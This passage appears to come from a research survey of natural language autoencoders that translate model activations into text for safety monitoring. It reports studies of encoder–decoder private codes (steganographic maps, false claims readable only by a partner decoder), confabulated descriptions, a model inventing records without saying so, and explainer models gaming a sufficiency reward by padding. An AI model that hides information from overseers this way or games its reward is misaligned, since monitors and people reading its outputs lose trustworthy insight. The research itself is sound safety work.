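The researchers recommend that every evaluation include tasks of this kind, along with a run in which the oracle receives no activation. The run without an activation is equivalent to scoring a summary's decoder without the summary. It would also be useful in the auditing game, because a verbalizer that still mentioned the Oxford study when given an unrelated vector would be working from memory.

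An oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" can guess the answer from the question. An NLA receives no question, so an unprompted mention of Russian is stronger evidence. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report a result consistent with the worry about paraphrase. They took verbalizers, which had learned to describe activations, and models that had learned only to reproduce the words before an activation, and trained both to answer questions. The second group often did as well and took fewer resources to train.

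*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes several partial remedies, including better conversational training data, activations from more layers and positions, and text that the target model wrote. It predicts that replacing the task of predicting nearby words would help most, but does not yet offer a task that works better at scale.

### Use in late 2026

Anthropic has since made tools that translate activations into text part of its routine safety work, and some of its production monitors are based on them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why the company's interpretability team has moved toward such applications. Newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much more than earlier Claude models, so monitors that read only the written text may miss more. Investigators also need to find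 out why models misbehaved in real incidents, including attacks on other people's computer systems. Lindsey's team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

NLAs in particular require a lot of computation, which limits how widely they can be used. A description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every activation at one layer of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this roughly the practical limit for a single transcript, and investigators have to choose which parts of a longer one to read.

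## Private codes between encoder and decoder

A private code is wording that carries information from an encoder to its decoder but not to other readers. If an NLA developed one, its descriptions could score well even if a human reader learned little about the activation from them. The clearest early example involves images instead of text.

### Photographs recoverable from maps

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained the image-translation system of Zhu and colleagues on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. Steganography means concealing a message inside something that looks ordinary. One network, *G*, turned photographs into maps, and another, *F*, turned the maps back into photographs. One photograph showed a white roof with black dots. The generated map was solid grey in that area, yet the rebuilt photograph had all the dots in the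 right places.

A map leaves out roof colours and individual trees, so many photographs fit the same map. But training penalised *F* for every detail it failed to restore, and *G* could lower that penalty by storing the details in the map without changing how the map looked.

When Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast of a generated map, areas that had looked blank turned out to contain a fine pattern. To test whether *F* relied on this pattern, they added random noise *n* to the maps and measured how much the rebuilt photographs changed:

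*V* = E[ ‖*F*(*G*(*x*) + *n*) − *F*(*G*(*x*))‖₁ ]

Here *x* is a photograph, and the bars with the subscript mean the sum of the absolute differences between matching pixels. *V* came close to its maximum when the noise had a typical size of only 3 out of 256 brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. Saving the map as a JPEG, a format that discards fine detail, also destroyed the reconstruction. Smooth noise, which shifts neighbouring pixels together, had little effect. *F* therefore got most of its information from the faint pattern rather than from the parts of the map that a person would read.

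The researchers could also edit the hidden message. They pasted a tree onto a field in a photograph, generated a new map and recorded how it differed from the original. They did the same with a tree in another spot. When they added both differences to the original map, *F* produced a photograph with both trees. Adding one of the differences to an unrelated map did not reliably produce a tree.

They could also make *F* produce almost any photograph they chose by adding a faint pattern to almost any map. The pattern needed became fainter as training went on, so *F* was becoming more sensitive to such patterns while *G* was learning to write them. The network that penalised unrealistic pictures did not prevent the code, because the maps still looked realistic.

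### Codes, false statements and odd style

A strange or false description is not necessarily in code. The table shows four reports of a rainy morning.

| Report | Its own decoder returns | An outside reader returns | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It snowed this morning." | Snowy morning | Snowy morning | False statement, read literally |
| "Of rain, this morning, there was much." | Rainy morning | Rainy morning | True statement in an odd style |
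| "It snowed this morning." | Rainy morning | Snowy morning | Private code in a false statement |
| "It rained!" | Rainy morning | Rain, at an unknown time | Private code in a true statement |

"It snowed this morning" appears twice because a tester can't tell from the text alone whether it is a code. The tester also needs to know how the partner decoder and an outside reader each interpret it. In the last report, the partner takes the exclamation mark to mean that the rain fell in the morning, much as *F* got information about the roof from the faint pattern in the maps.

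Near misses and quotations are not private codes either. If an explanation names the wrong king from the right dynasty, any informed reader can still tell which dynasty the text is about, and anyone can read a quotation.

### How joint training produces a code

A code can develop without any plan:

1. By chance, the encoder uses exclamation marks slightly more often for rainy mornings than for rainy evenings.
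2. Training reduces the decoder's errors on these reports, so the decoder begins to treat an exclamation mark as weak evidence of morning.
3. Reports of rainy mornings now score better with an exclamation mark, so training makes the encoder use it more often for them.
4. The mark becomes a more reliable signal, and the decoder relies on it more.

Denamganaï relates this to the signalling games of the philosopher David Lewis, in which a signal means whatever the sender and receiver have settled on. A verbalizer learns to write for the reconstructor, but people then read its descriptions, and training on the reconstruction score does not teach it to write for them.

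Freezing the decoder would stop the cycle at step 2, but the encoder could still learn to exploit the decoder's existing quirks. Chu and colleagues exploited such quirks themselves when they searched for patterns that made a trained *F* produce a chosen photograph.

In NLA training, the warm start and the KL penalty discourage private codes, and the warm start appears to matter a lot. In early experiments without a warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some runs degenerate into garbled text while the FVE increased. They have not seen this in runs with a warm start, but they expect it would happen with enough further training.

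### Rewording the descriptions

If a code depends on exact wording, rewording the text should break it, just as JPEG compression broke the code in the maps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the text, translating it into French, or reordering its bullet points reduced FVE only slightly, which is evidence against such a code. These losses also didn't grow during training, as they should have if the encoder and decoder had been gradually developing one.

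Two other changes caused much larger losses, which may have grown late in training. One compressed the description to two or three sentences, and the other made it coherent by removing contradictory claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute the losses to missing information, since both changes remove content. This is plausible, but a code would have produced the same result. If a summary shortens "It rained hard from eight until noon!" to "It rained," the decoder loses how hard and when it rained, which any reader could have used, and the exclamation mark, which only the decoder could have used.

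Contradictory claims can also be informative through their ordinary meaning. A description that calls a user a nurse in one line and a surgeon in another can't be entirely right, but any reader can infer from it that the user probably works in medicine. An independent decoder would help distinguish ordinary meaning from a private code, because losing ordinary content should hurt both decoders, while losing a code should hurt only the encoder's partner.

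In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Hiskias Dingeto ran similar tests on a publicly released NLA for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. A rebuilt activation scores 0 if it is no closer to its own original than to unrelated activations, and 1 if it is perfect.

| Change to the description | Score | Share of original score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 | 89% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 0.70 | 83% |
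| Mask function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 | 85% |
| Shuffle all the words | 0.32 | 37% |
| Mask content words | 0.04 | 4% |

The reconstructor depends heavily on the content words but much less on the choice of synonym, as one would expect if it uses the meaning of the text.

Denamganaï had predicted that outside rewording would do far more damage than it did. On a scale where switching to an unrelated description counts as 100%, rewording typically caused 2.1% damage, while shuffling the words caused 15.2%. Denamganaï concludes that any convention the pair shares concerns word order rather than word choice. However, shuffling also disrupts ordinary meaning. "The dog chased the boy" and "the boy chased the dog" contain the same words, so a decoder with no private code would also do worse on shuffled text.

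Denamganaï's comparison gives some sign of a preference for the partner's wording. Replacements chosen by an outside model did more damage than the same amount of replacement chosen by the verbalizer, by 7.3 percentage points with a standard error of 3.4. The outside model had the same pretraining as the NLA, so the two may share habits that a less closely related rewriter would have disrupted.

### An experiment with known contents

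Dingeto also built a setting in which the true content of every activation is known. A program wrote short stories by filling five gaps in a template: a character's name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto trained a small language model on 120,000 of these stories, then took an activation from a point after the name, place and object but before the activity and ending. The activation can't contain the last two, because the model hadn't processed them yet.

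After a warm start on correct descriptions of whole stories, a verbalizer and a reconstructor train together on these activations. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass, and later juggles and finds a bead. The table compares these details with the verbalizer's description. The last column shows how much the score falls when Dingeto replaces the word in the description with another of the same type, such as a different place.

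| Detail | Story | Description | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | forest | market | 0.10 |
| Object | compass | mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | juggle | paint | 0.14 |
| Ending | bead | shell | 0.00 |

The description scores 0.94, although four of its five details are false. Dingeto counts a word as grounded if replacing it lowers the score by more than 0.05. By this measure, the reconstruction depends on "market", "mirror" and "paint". The activation can't contain the activity that "paint" describes, so the word must give the reconstructor information about something else.

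Words that were grounded but false appeared in all five standard runs, three with these stories and two with a second template about a marketplace. For the affected details, the share of grounded words exceeded the share of true ones by 30 to 80 percentage points. Missing information does not fully explain the false wording, because in the marketplace runs simple probes recovered some details from the activation 55% to 72% of the time, while the verbalizer stated them correctly only 15% to 26% of the time.

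A grounded false word could still be an ordinary near miss, so Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never seen the pair's descriptions. The share of words in the coded positions that were grounded fell from 53–89% with the original reconstructor to 8–23% with the independent one. True claims remained grounded, so the drop was not just the result of a weaker reconstructor. The result was similar when the independent reconstructor was trained on descriptions with different sentences and a different order of details. This is good evidence that the false words carried information that only the original reconstructor could use.

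### Training the target model

Dingeto's proposed remedy changes the target model instead of the NLA. The method, called RECAP, adds simple linear classifiers, or heads, that try to read chosen content from the activation while the target model trains:

Loss = *L*<sub>LM</sub> + *w* · *L*<sub>heads</sub>

*L*<sub>LM</sub> is the usual penalty for predicting the next token badly, *L*<sub>heads</sub> is the penalty for reading the chosen content incorrectly, and *w* sets the balance between them. The target model learns to store the content in a form that a simple classifier can read. Dingeto then checks the result with newly trained probes, because the heads could have developed a private code with the target model.

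An alternative that needs no labels is to train the target model to make its activations more like their reconstructions. Dingeto tried this and found that it removed content from the activations, because anything missing from the reconstruction counted as an error.

With RECAP, codes appeared in none of the five runs of the story experiments. New probes read all the chosen content correctly, and new verbalizers stated the chosen details correctly nearly every time. The target model's prediction loss rose by only 0.001 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). In a further test with one set of stories, choosing just one detail prevented codes in all the others. Dingeto had expected the codes to move to the unprotected details and does not know why they didn't.

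The remedy transferred only partly to Pythia-160M, a pretrained model with 160 million parameters. Dingeto chose 64 common words and trained the model to keep a readable record of which ones had occurred recently. A new probe, given one passage that contained a word and one that did not, ranked them correctly 97% to 99% of the time, compared with 77% to 80% without RECAP. The model's loss increased by an estimated 0.010 nats, too little to distinguish from zero, but with 512 words the increase was between 0.14 and 0.20 nats.

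With RECAP, 44% to 46% of the words that verbalizers for the Pythia model named had really occurred, compared with 6% or less without it. Even with RECAP, most of the named words were wrong. The share of grounded words exceeded the share of true ones by 33 points, down from 42. Dingeto measured this gap with the pair's own reconstructor, so it is unclear how much of it comes from a private code.

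RECAP also has to be kept up during later training. When Dingeto continued to train the Pythia model without the heads, most of the added readability disappeared within 250 steps. Using the heads at every tenth step preserved most of it. Developers must also decide in advance what content to protect and supply correct labels for it, which is easy for words in a text but hard for a model's intentions. One of the main attractions of NLAs was that they did not need such labels.

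### What a paraphrase test can miss

The rewording tests found little sign of a code, while the story experiment found codes every time. Part of the difference probably comes from the setup. The warm start in the story experiment taught the verbalizer to name all five details, including two that the activation could not contain. Those positions had to hold some word, and the reconstructor could learn to use whatever appeared there. A Claude NLA writes several hundred tokens of free text and can leave out what it can't determine. Its warm-start summaries also covered only text the target model had already read.

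The tests also detect different things. A paraphrase of Mia's description might be "Carrying a mirror, Mia walks through the market", which keeps both coded words. A French translation would replace "mirror" with "miroir", but a reconstructor that knows French would probably treat the two words alike. Rewording can therefore expose a code that depends on word choice, order or punctuation, but it leaves intact a code made of false claims. Larger NLAs could conceivably use such codes, since the pair in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal pair while making mostly implausible claims.

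Other evidence makes such a code less likely in ordinary NLAs. In the experiment that changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, Claude often changed its rhyme to match, although it had not trained with the encoder and decoder, so in that case the word had its usual meaning outside the pair too. Dingeto's audit of the released Qwen NLA found that only about 2% of specific claims were grounded. This is a serious weakness in other respects, but individual false claims could form a code only if the reconstruction depended on them.

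The independent-decoder test is more direct, and Audrey Anurin has tried a version of it on released NLAs by giving one model's descriptions to another model's reconstructor. Denamganaï reports that the descriptions remained usable, with a loss equal to roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Some of that loss may come from differences between the models, so it does not measure the size of a private code. The result still suggests that much of the information is in language another decoder can read.

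These results are all averages or come from small samples, so a code that appeared only in rare situations would hardly affect them. In Denamganaï's test, 5% of the rewrites moved the reconstruction more than a quarter as far as an unrelated description would have, even though a language-model judge had found no change in meaning. Denamganaï could not predict from the text which rewrites would do this. The judge may have missed subtle changes in meaning, or the encoder and decoder may have relied on particular wording.

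## Truth: whether individual claims are correct when the score is high

A description that contains no private code can still be wrong. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a source that reads "Jonn Hart is a stage name his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell". The NLA's description was correctly about a person's real name, but gave it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. Two of the invented surnames end in "ell", like the real one, so even the errors may partly reflect the source.

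### Three questions about one claim

A tester can ask three questions about a claim, and the answers can differ: is it true of the text, does the reconstruction depend on it, and would it score higher than a similar false claim?

A claim is grounded if changing it lowers the score by more than a chosen threshold τ:

*r*(*z*) − *r*(*z′*) > τ

Here *r* is the reconstruction score, *z* is the description, and *z′* is the same description with only that claim changed. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* gives examples of grounded and ungrounded claims, both true and false, from the story about Mia, who is in a forest and later juggles. The true claims in the table come from a description of a model trained with RECAP, Dingeto's method for keeping chosen content readable, and the false ones come from a description of an ordinary model.

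| | True of the story | False of the story |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | "forest" (score falls by 0.32) | "market" (score falls by 0.10) |
| Not grounded | "juggle" (no change) | "shell" (no change) |

The activation comes from a point before Mia juggles, so "juggle" is a lucky guess. Dingeto checked 800 claims about later events in such stories and found 94 true, close to the 100 expected from guessing among eight options.

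The score favours the truth only if

*r*(*z*<sub>true</sub>) > *r*(*z*<sub>false</sub>)

for two descriptions that differ in one claim. Grounding alone doesn't establish this. The score was higher with "market" than with the place that Dingeto substituted for it, but that leaves open whether "forest" would have scored higher still.

### How often claims are false

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the text that produced the activations. Claims about a text's theme, such as that it concerns the records of Korea's Joseon dynasty, were right more often than claims that named a person or gave a quotation. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For example, one description cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the dynasty's official annals, but the text was about Korean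 historical records and didn't mention that work.

The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and looked for the final token's claims in the earlier descriptions. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. Recurrence is useful to an investigator, but it is weaker evidence than ten separate confirmations because neighbouring activations come from almost the same text and can lead to the same mistake. Themes also recur more naturally than details, so recurrence may partly favour the kind of claim that is usually right anyway.

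Lek and colleagues measured error rates for the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each description into claims and checked them against the source. Another judge was given only the description and had to classify the source by properties such as topic, sentiment and tense, or pick its true continuation from ten candidates.

| NLA for | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Properties classified correctly | Continuation picked correctly |
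|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

A description can therefore be useful even if most of its claims fail the check, because a nearly correct claim may be enough to pick the right continuation.

Lek and colleagues ran a harder test using pairs of similar sources that give different answers to the same question. For the question "Who lent the book?", a pair might be "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book." Without a description, the judge could only guess. With descriptions from NLAs that the researchers had trained themselves, the judge gave the right answer a geometric average probability of about 68% to 82%. The descriptions therefore contained some specific information as well as the general subject.

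The first column of the table includes details that the source neither states nor implies, so it is not the share of claims proved false. Rates also vary with the judge and the definition. Dingeto reports that 74.7% of claims in randomly drawn descriptions were false. When an outside judge chose the most truthful of five descriptions, the rate fell only to 68.8%, so an investigator can't get rid of the problem by sampling again.

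### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto audited the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B to find out how many specific claims its reconstructions depend on. The audit had three steps:

1. The verbalizer describes an activation recorded from ordinary web text.
2. A language model picks out the most noticeable specific claims and changes one of them to a false alternative, leaving the rest of the description alone.
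3. The reconstructor rebuilds the activation from both versions, and Dingeto compares the scores.

The unedited descriptions scored 0.84 on average. The table shows how many of the 1,517 claims were grounded at three thresholds.

| Required fall in score | Claims grounded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% | 3.2–5.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% | 1.5–2.9% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% | 1.0–2.2% |

One language model that Dingeto tried made valid edits only 68.4% of the time. Most of its bad edits also rewrote text around the claim, which made grounding look about seven times as common as it was. The audit used a different model, whose edits were valid 99.3% of the time.

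Dingeto calls the figure of about 2% a lower bound because the score is not very sensitive. In a control, Dingeto added candidate topics to descriptions and used the score to rank the topics. When the activation was known to encode a topic, the score picked out that topic only 28% of the time. So removing a claim may not measurably lower the score, even when the claim matches something in the activation.

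Many details also seem to be missing from the activation, and if they are, claims about them can't be based on it. Dingeto trained probes to read either the gist of the text or its specific facts from a single activation. After correcting for chance, the probes recovered about 18% of the gist and 6% of the facts. For 316 false claims whose correct value was a single token, a probe ranked the correct value among its top 50 guesses only 4.7% of the time.

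A 2026 forum post, *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, appears to contradict the audit. Its author trained an NLA for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and found that the text did not support about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the NLA's descriptions. But swapping all of these details at once for others of the same type lowered the FVE by 0.219, while rewriting the topics and styles lowered it by 0.072. For Anthropic's released NLAs, the drops were 0.394 and 0.103.

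These results are compatible with Dingeto's if the details in a description overlap in what they imply. In one of the post's examples, "Bing Maps" became "Stripe Payment" and "Redmond, WA" became "Austin", and the reconstruction got much worse. Changing the description's "technical geospatial context" to a "financial accounting scenario" made almost no difference. "Bing Maps" already implies a technical text about maps, and so does much of the rest of the description. If one such detail changes, the others still indicate the subject, but if they all change, the subject is lost. A description can therefore convey the right theme through details that are false.

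Deleting a claim is a gentler test than replacing it because it adds no new falsehood. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting false ones, but truth may not be the direct cause. True claims are more often thematic, and deleting a theme may hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a detail, whether or not the detail is correct. Comparing true and false claims of the same type would settle this.

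### Comparing a true description with a close rival

Denamganaï tested whether a true description scores higher than one that differs from it in a single claim. An outside model wrote the altered descriptions, keeping the original's grammar and length. The reconstructor turned both descriptions into vectors, and the one whose vector was closer to the real activation scored higher.

| Rival | How often the original won |
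|---|---|
| Description of another activation | 100% (320 of 320) |
| Same description with one claim falsified | 60.2% |
| Same description with one word replaced mechanically | 48.0–50.9% |

The 60.2% figure comes from only 35 conversations, with a standard error of 6.7 points and a 95% interval of 47.1% to 72.8%, which includes the 50% expected by chance. Denamganaï still sees a weak signal of truth, because six ways of replacing a word without deliberately falsifying a claim all gave results close to 50%. Falsifying two or four claims did not make the rivals clearly easier to reject, but these rivals also differed from the original by only one or two words.

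If the two versions are equally likely to be true before scoring, a higher score multiplies the odds in favour of that version by 60.2/39.8, or about 1.5. This likelihood ratio would be 0.9 and 2.7 at the ends of the interval. The evidence is weak, though stronger than that from Denamganaï's retrieval test, which has a ratio of about 1.001. That test measures only whether a description is closer to its own activation than to 39 others, and a single wrong word hardly affects the result.

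The geometry shows why small errors are so hard to detect. Replacing one word moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the 22 degrees by which it already misses the activation. Treating these angles as the sides of a right-angled triangle gives the new error:

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

The edit therefore adds about 0.06 degrees, which matches the average Denamganaï measured for rivals with one false claim. If the movement tilted just two degrees toward the activation, the increase would disappear and the false version could score higher.

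An outside model wrote the rivals, so the reconstructor might have reacted to unfamiliar wording rather than falsehood. Denamganaï's rewrite control makes this unlikely, because rewording by an outside model that preserved the meaning typically did little damage and left retrieval unchanged at 91.7%. The rivals also kept 96% to 98% of the verbalizer's words.

The comparison favored the NLA because the reconstructor had trained with the verbalizer and the score used the real activation, which a human reader can't interpret. A judge removed edits that had not changed the meaning, such as replacing "benefits" with "advantages". It confirmed only 48% of the rivals meant to falsify one claim, which is partly why the sample is so small.

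In another way the comparison may have been unfair. Denamganaï assumes that the verbalizer's original claims are true, but Lek and colleagues found most claims unsupported in the released NLA for the same Qwen model. If the original claim was already false, the contest was between two falsehoods, and no score could have favoured the truth. Suppose only a quarter of the original claims were true and the score chose at random between false ones. The overall result of 60.2% would then mean that the score favoured the true claims about 91% of the time:

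0.25 × 0.91 + 0.75 × 0.50 ≈ 0.60

This is only an illustration, and the claims in Denamganaï's conversations may have been more accurate. But it shows why we can't tell from the experiment whether the score is a poor measure of truth or the verbalizer seldom produces true claims. Either way, the higher-scoring version of a description will often be false.

Dingeto avoided this assumption in a test on the small model Pythia-160M, where a program could check whether a word had occurred in the recent text. Dingeto replaced words that the verbalizer had stated correctly with words that had not occurred. For a model trained with RECAP, a random false word lowered the score by 0.173 on average, from about 0.304 for an honest description. The least damaging false word lowered it by only 0.022. The score therefore favoured true words over random false ones, but anyone who could try several false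 words would find one that barely lowered the score.

A probe that reads the activation directly was much more accurate. It gave words that had occurred a higher score than these carefully chosen lies 95.2% of the time, compared with 50.8% on a model trained without RECAP. This advantage applied only to the 64 words that RECAP had trained the model to keep readable.

### Truth of the text and truth of the state

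In all these results, researchers judged claims against the input text, because that is what they can check. Lek and colleagues excluded predictions of later text and claims about hidden computation from their error rates, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues limit their conclusions to claims about the input. But a description is meant to be about the model's internal state, so a claim that is wrong about the text may still be correct about that state.

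The conversation in which Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English speaker in Russian is a likely example. A judge with only the English text would have marked "the user is Russian" as unsupported, but the model's later reply and the faulty training examples both suggest that the model did represent the user as Russian.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions from a natural language autoencoder (NLA) can reveal information that the text doesn't state. They collected blog posts, book excerpts and English essays for which they knew the writer's age group, the historical period or the writer's native language, and removed any text that stated or directly implied the answer. They then asked Qwen3-8B for the answer in 32 different wordings, giving it either the text or an NLA's descriptions of Qwen3-8B's own activations.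 The model was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording.

A judge who demands a supporting quotation could mark many of these correct claims as unsupported. But their correctness does not prove that the model had already reached the conclusions itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so the text contained clues, presumably in its style. The verbalizer may have found those clues in the activation and drawn the conclusions on its own.

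In another test, Qwen3-8B had to look up a record with a broken tool, and it invented the record without saying so. Descriptions of its activations included phrases such as "mock license records". A judge who took the model's reply at face value would see "mock" as an error, although it was the most important word in the description. Descriptions of honest transcripts suggested an invention only about 1% of the time, so the verbalizer was not producing such descriptions indiscriminately. How often it caught real inventions varied widely between training runs.

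Conversely, a claim can be true of the text but still be a guess about the activation, because an activation doesn't keep every detail of a conversation. The word "juggle" in the story about Mia was such a guess.

The error rate for claims about the text may therefore overstate or understate the error rate for claims about the state. Denamganaï argues that claims about the text are the easy case because they can be checked against the conversation, and that an NLA that gets them wrong gives no evidence that it will be right about claims nobody can check. This is a good reason not to trust an unconfirmed claim about a model's intentions, but it does not show that such claims are usually false. Dingeto's probes suggest that verbalizers invent names and numbers partly because the activation no longer contains them. An intention that shapes the model's next words may be easier to find in the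 activation, and Denamganaï accepts that an NLA might do better on claims about such intentions.

Denamganaï proposes to test this by changing the model's state while leaving the transcript alone, for example by adding a vector that makes the model behave more deceptively. The same transcript would then accompany two different states, and a judge who read only the transcript could do no better than chance at telling them apart. If an NLA's score was higher for the right description more often than chance, the evidence must have come from the activation. The tester would first have to confirm that the vector had the intended effect, for instance by reading what the model writes next.

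## What training for the score does to the text

A round-trip score can be used to test a finished text or to train the model that writes it, as in a natural language autoencoder (NLA). Training on the score can improve the text, but it also makes a high score weaker evidence that the text is faithful.

Suppose an encoder writes 100 descriptions, half of them faithful, and 45 of the faithful ones and 5 of the unfaithful ones pass the round-trip test. If training made the encoder write only descriptions like the 50 that passed, the faithful share of its output would rise from 50% to 90%. But every description would now pass, so the test could no longer help distinguish the faithful ones from the unfaithful ones. If the unfaithful descriptions scored slightly higher, perhaps because an invented detail gave the decoder a useful clue, further training would make the encoder write more of them,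 raising the score while lowering the faithful share.

### An experiment with exact answers

Observing this directly requires knowing which explanations are true. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) meets this condition by using authorization policies, which are programs that allow or block an AI agent's actions. A decision can depend on ten features, such as the tool the agent wants to use and the user's role. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can work out exactly which features settled each decision.

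The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter language model to explain decisions by citing features. In one version, the reward measured sufficiency, meaning how far the cited features settle the decision on their own. This is close to a round trip, because a decoder that knew the policy could recover the decision from a sufficient set of features. After 150 training steps, the model scored 0.940 on this reward for policies it had not trained on, but its true score, which also penalises irrelevant features, had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

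The model had learned to pad its explanations. One of them cited eight features when only three mattered. Eight features that include the right three are still sufficient, so they earn the maximum reward. But precision is only 3/8, so even with perfect recall the true score is 2 × 0.375 / 1.375, or 0.55. When the researchers used the true score as the reward, the same model averaged 0.87, so a lack of ability did not cause the decline. The sufficiency reward did some damage in all ten replication runs and clear damage in seven.

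Arunkumar and colleagues could also detect the weakness before any training by scoring prepared explanations of known quality. The sufficiency reward gave the worse of two explanations the higher score 21% of the time. A developer could run the same test on a round-trip score before using it as a reward.

### Starting from false descriptions

Nobody can compute the true description of an activation, but researchers can change what a verbalizer writes at the start and see how training changes it. Zhang and Turner (2026) did this in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* by altering Claude's guesses, which the verbalizer learns to imitate in the warm start. They used Anthropic's published code and the open model Qwen2.5-7B.

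Zhang and Turner first added the same sentence to every guess: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The verbalizer learned to end every description with it. Reinforcement learning then ran for about 780 iterations, and the sentence disappeared within the first 100. Its wording was the same for every activation, so it gave the reconstructor no information, and it took up space in descriptions limited to 150 tokens. Zhang and Turner then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves, which should have been harder to remove. After 100 iterations, 9% of descriptions still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 only 0.6% did.

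Training therefore removes content that does not vary with the activation, but the same reasoning does not apply to false content that does vary. For the main experiment, Claude wrote guesses that were related to the text but false. Given a notice about a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, it wrote that the craft began in Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. Before reinforcement learning, a reconstructor that had learned from these false guesses reached an FVE of 0.33, compared with 0.61 for one that had learned from normal guesses. Reinforcement learning removed nearly all of this difference.

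| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after | 7.6% | 0.7% |
| FVE after | 0.70 | 0.68 |

"Plausible" here means that a lenient language-model judge rated a claim as fitting the text, not that the claim sounds convincing. Training made the normal NLA less accurate and the other one very slightly more accurate. After training, one was eleven times as accurate as the other, but their scores were almost the same.

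Zhang and Turner offer two hypotheses. One is that a few true elements are enough for a good reconstruction. Even when told to make every statement false, Claude almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and the paragraph about the final token affects the reconstruction far more than the others do. An NLA trained only on those final paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67.

Their other hypothesis is that the false claims depend on the text in a pattern that the reconstructor can learn. Claude's instructions made this likely, because they asked for nonsense related to the text's real features. An independent reconstructor would help show whether the pattern is a private code or whether the false claims are just close to the truth. Both hypotheses could be true.

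A quick follow-up experiment suggests that very different kinds of text can earn a similar reward. An NLA that started by trying to quote the last 64 tokens also reached 0.67. Given a passage from Aristophanes about learning from one's enemies, it invented a passage about friendship in a similar antique style, with nearly the same closing phrase.

These experiments used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number Anthropic used. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 is much more accurate, with 64% of its claims about themes correct, 28% of those about names and 24% of those about details. Its FVE is 0.61, lower than that of either NLA in the table.

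### Whether errors increase during training

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant while they trained NLAs for Claude models. They take this as a sign that reinforcement learning does not directly encourage confabulation. However, the writing got steadily worse.

Lek and colleagues got a less favourable result when they trained NLAs for three open models, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus. They used three language-model judges to evaluate the descriptions throughout training: the one that answers questions from the description alone, the one that checks claims against the source, and a third that sees only the description and counts writing defects, such as unfinished sentences, contradictions and repetition.

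The descriptions became more informative. The main measure uses the pairs of similar sources that differ in, for example, who lent a book to whom:

Separation = log *p*(*y* | *z*<sub>matched</sub>) − log *p*(*y* | *z*<sub>rival</sub>)

Here *y* is the right answer for one source, *z*<sub>matched</sub> is that source's description, *z*<sub>rival</sub> is the other source's description, and *p* is the judge's probability. If both descriptions say only that someone lent a book, the separation is 0. The separation rose from 0.6–1.1 nats after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 nats within a few hundred updates. The judge's typical probability for the right answer rose from 60–67% after the warm start to 68–82% by the end.

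Errors increased at the same time. Lek and colleagues combined them in an index:

*I*(*t*) = ½ [ *R*(*t*)/*R*(0) + *D*(*t*)/*D*(0) ]

*R* is the share of claims that the source contradicts or does not support, *D* is the number of writing defects per description, and *t* is the stage of training, where 0 is the end of the warm start. The index correlated with FVE at 0.78 for Qwen, 0.96 for Gemma and 0.90 for Apertus.

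Those correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because any two quantities that rise during the same training run will be correlated. The index also mostly reflects the quality of the writing. Writing defects roughly doubled or more, while the share of unsupported claims rose by at most 11 percentage points from an already high level. There is therefore strong evidence that the writing gets worse, which agrees with what happened to the Claude NLAs. The evidence that claims become less accurate comes from smaller models, including the one that Zhang and Turner used. Larger models may avoid this problem, or the different judges and training settings may explain why the results differ.

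Some of the decline in writing quality may be avoidable. In informal experiments, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that basing the reward on the plain reconstruction error instead of its logarithm slowed training but gave substantially better writing at the same FVE.

### What squared error cannot reward

Lek and colleagues also identified a kind of information that the usual reward ignores, even with a perfect reconstructor. Activations and reconstructions both have length 1 in this method. If the reconstructor answers a description *z* with the vector *u*, its average squared error is

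E[ ‖*h* − *u*‖² | *z* ] = 1 + 1 − 2 *u* · μ(*z*)

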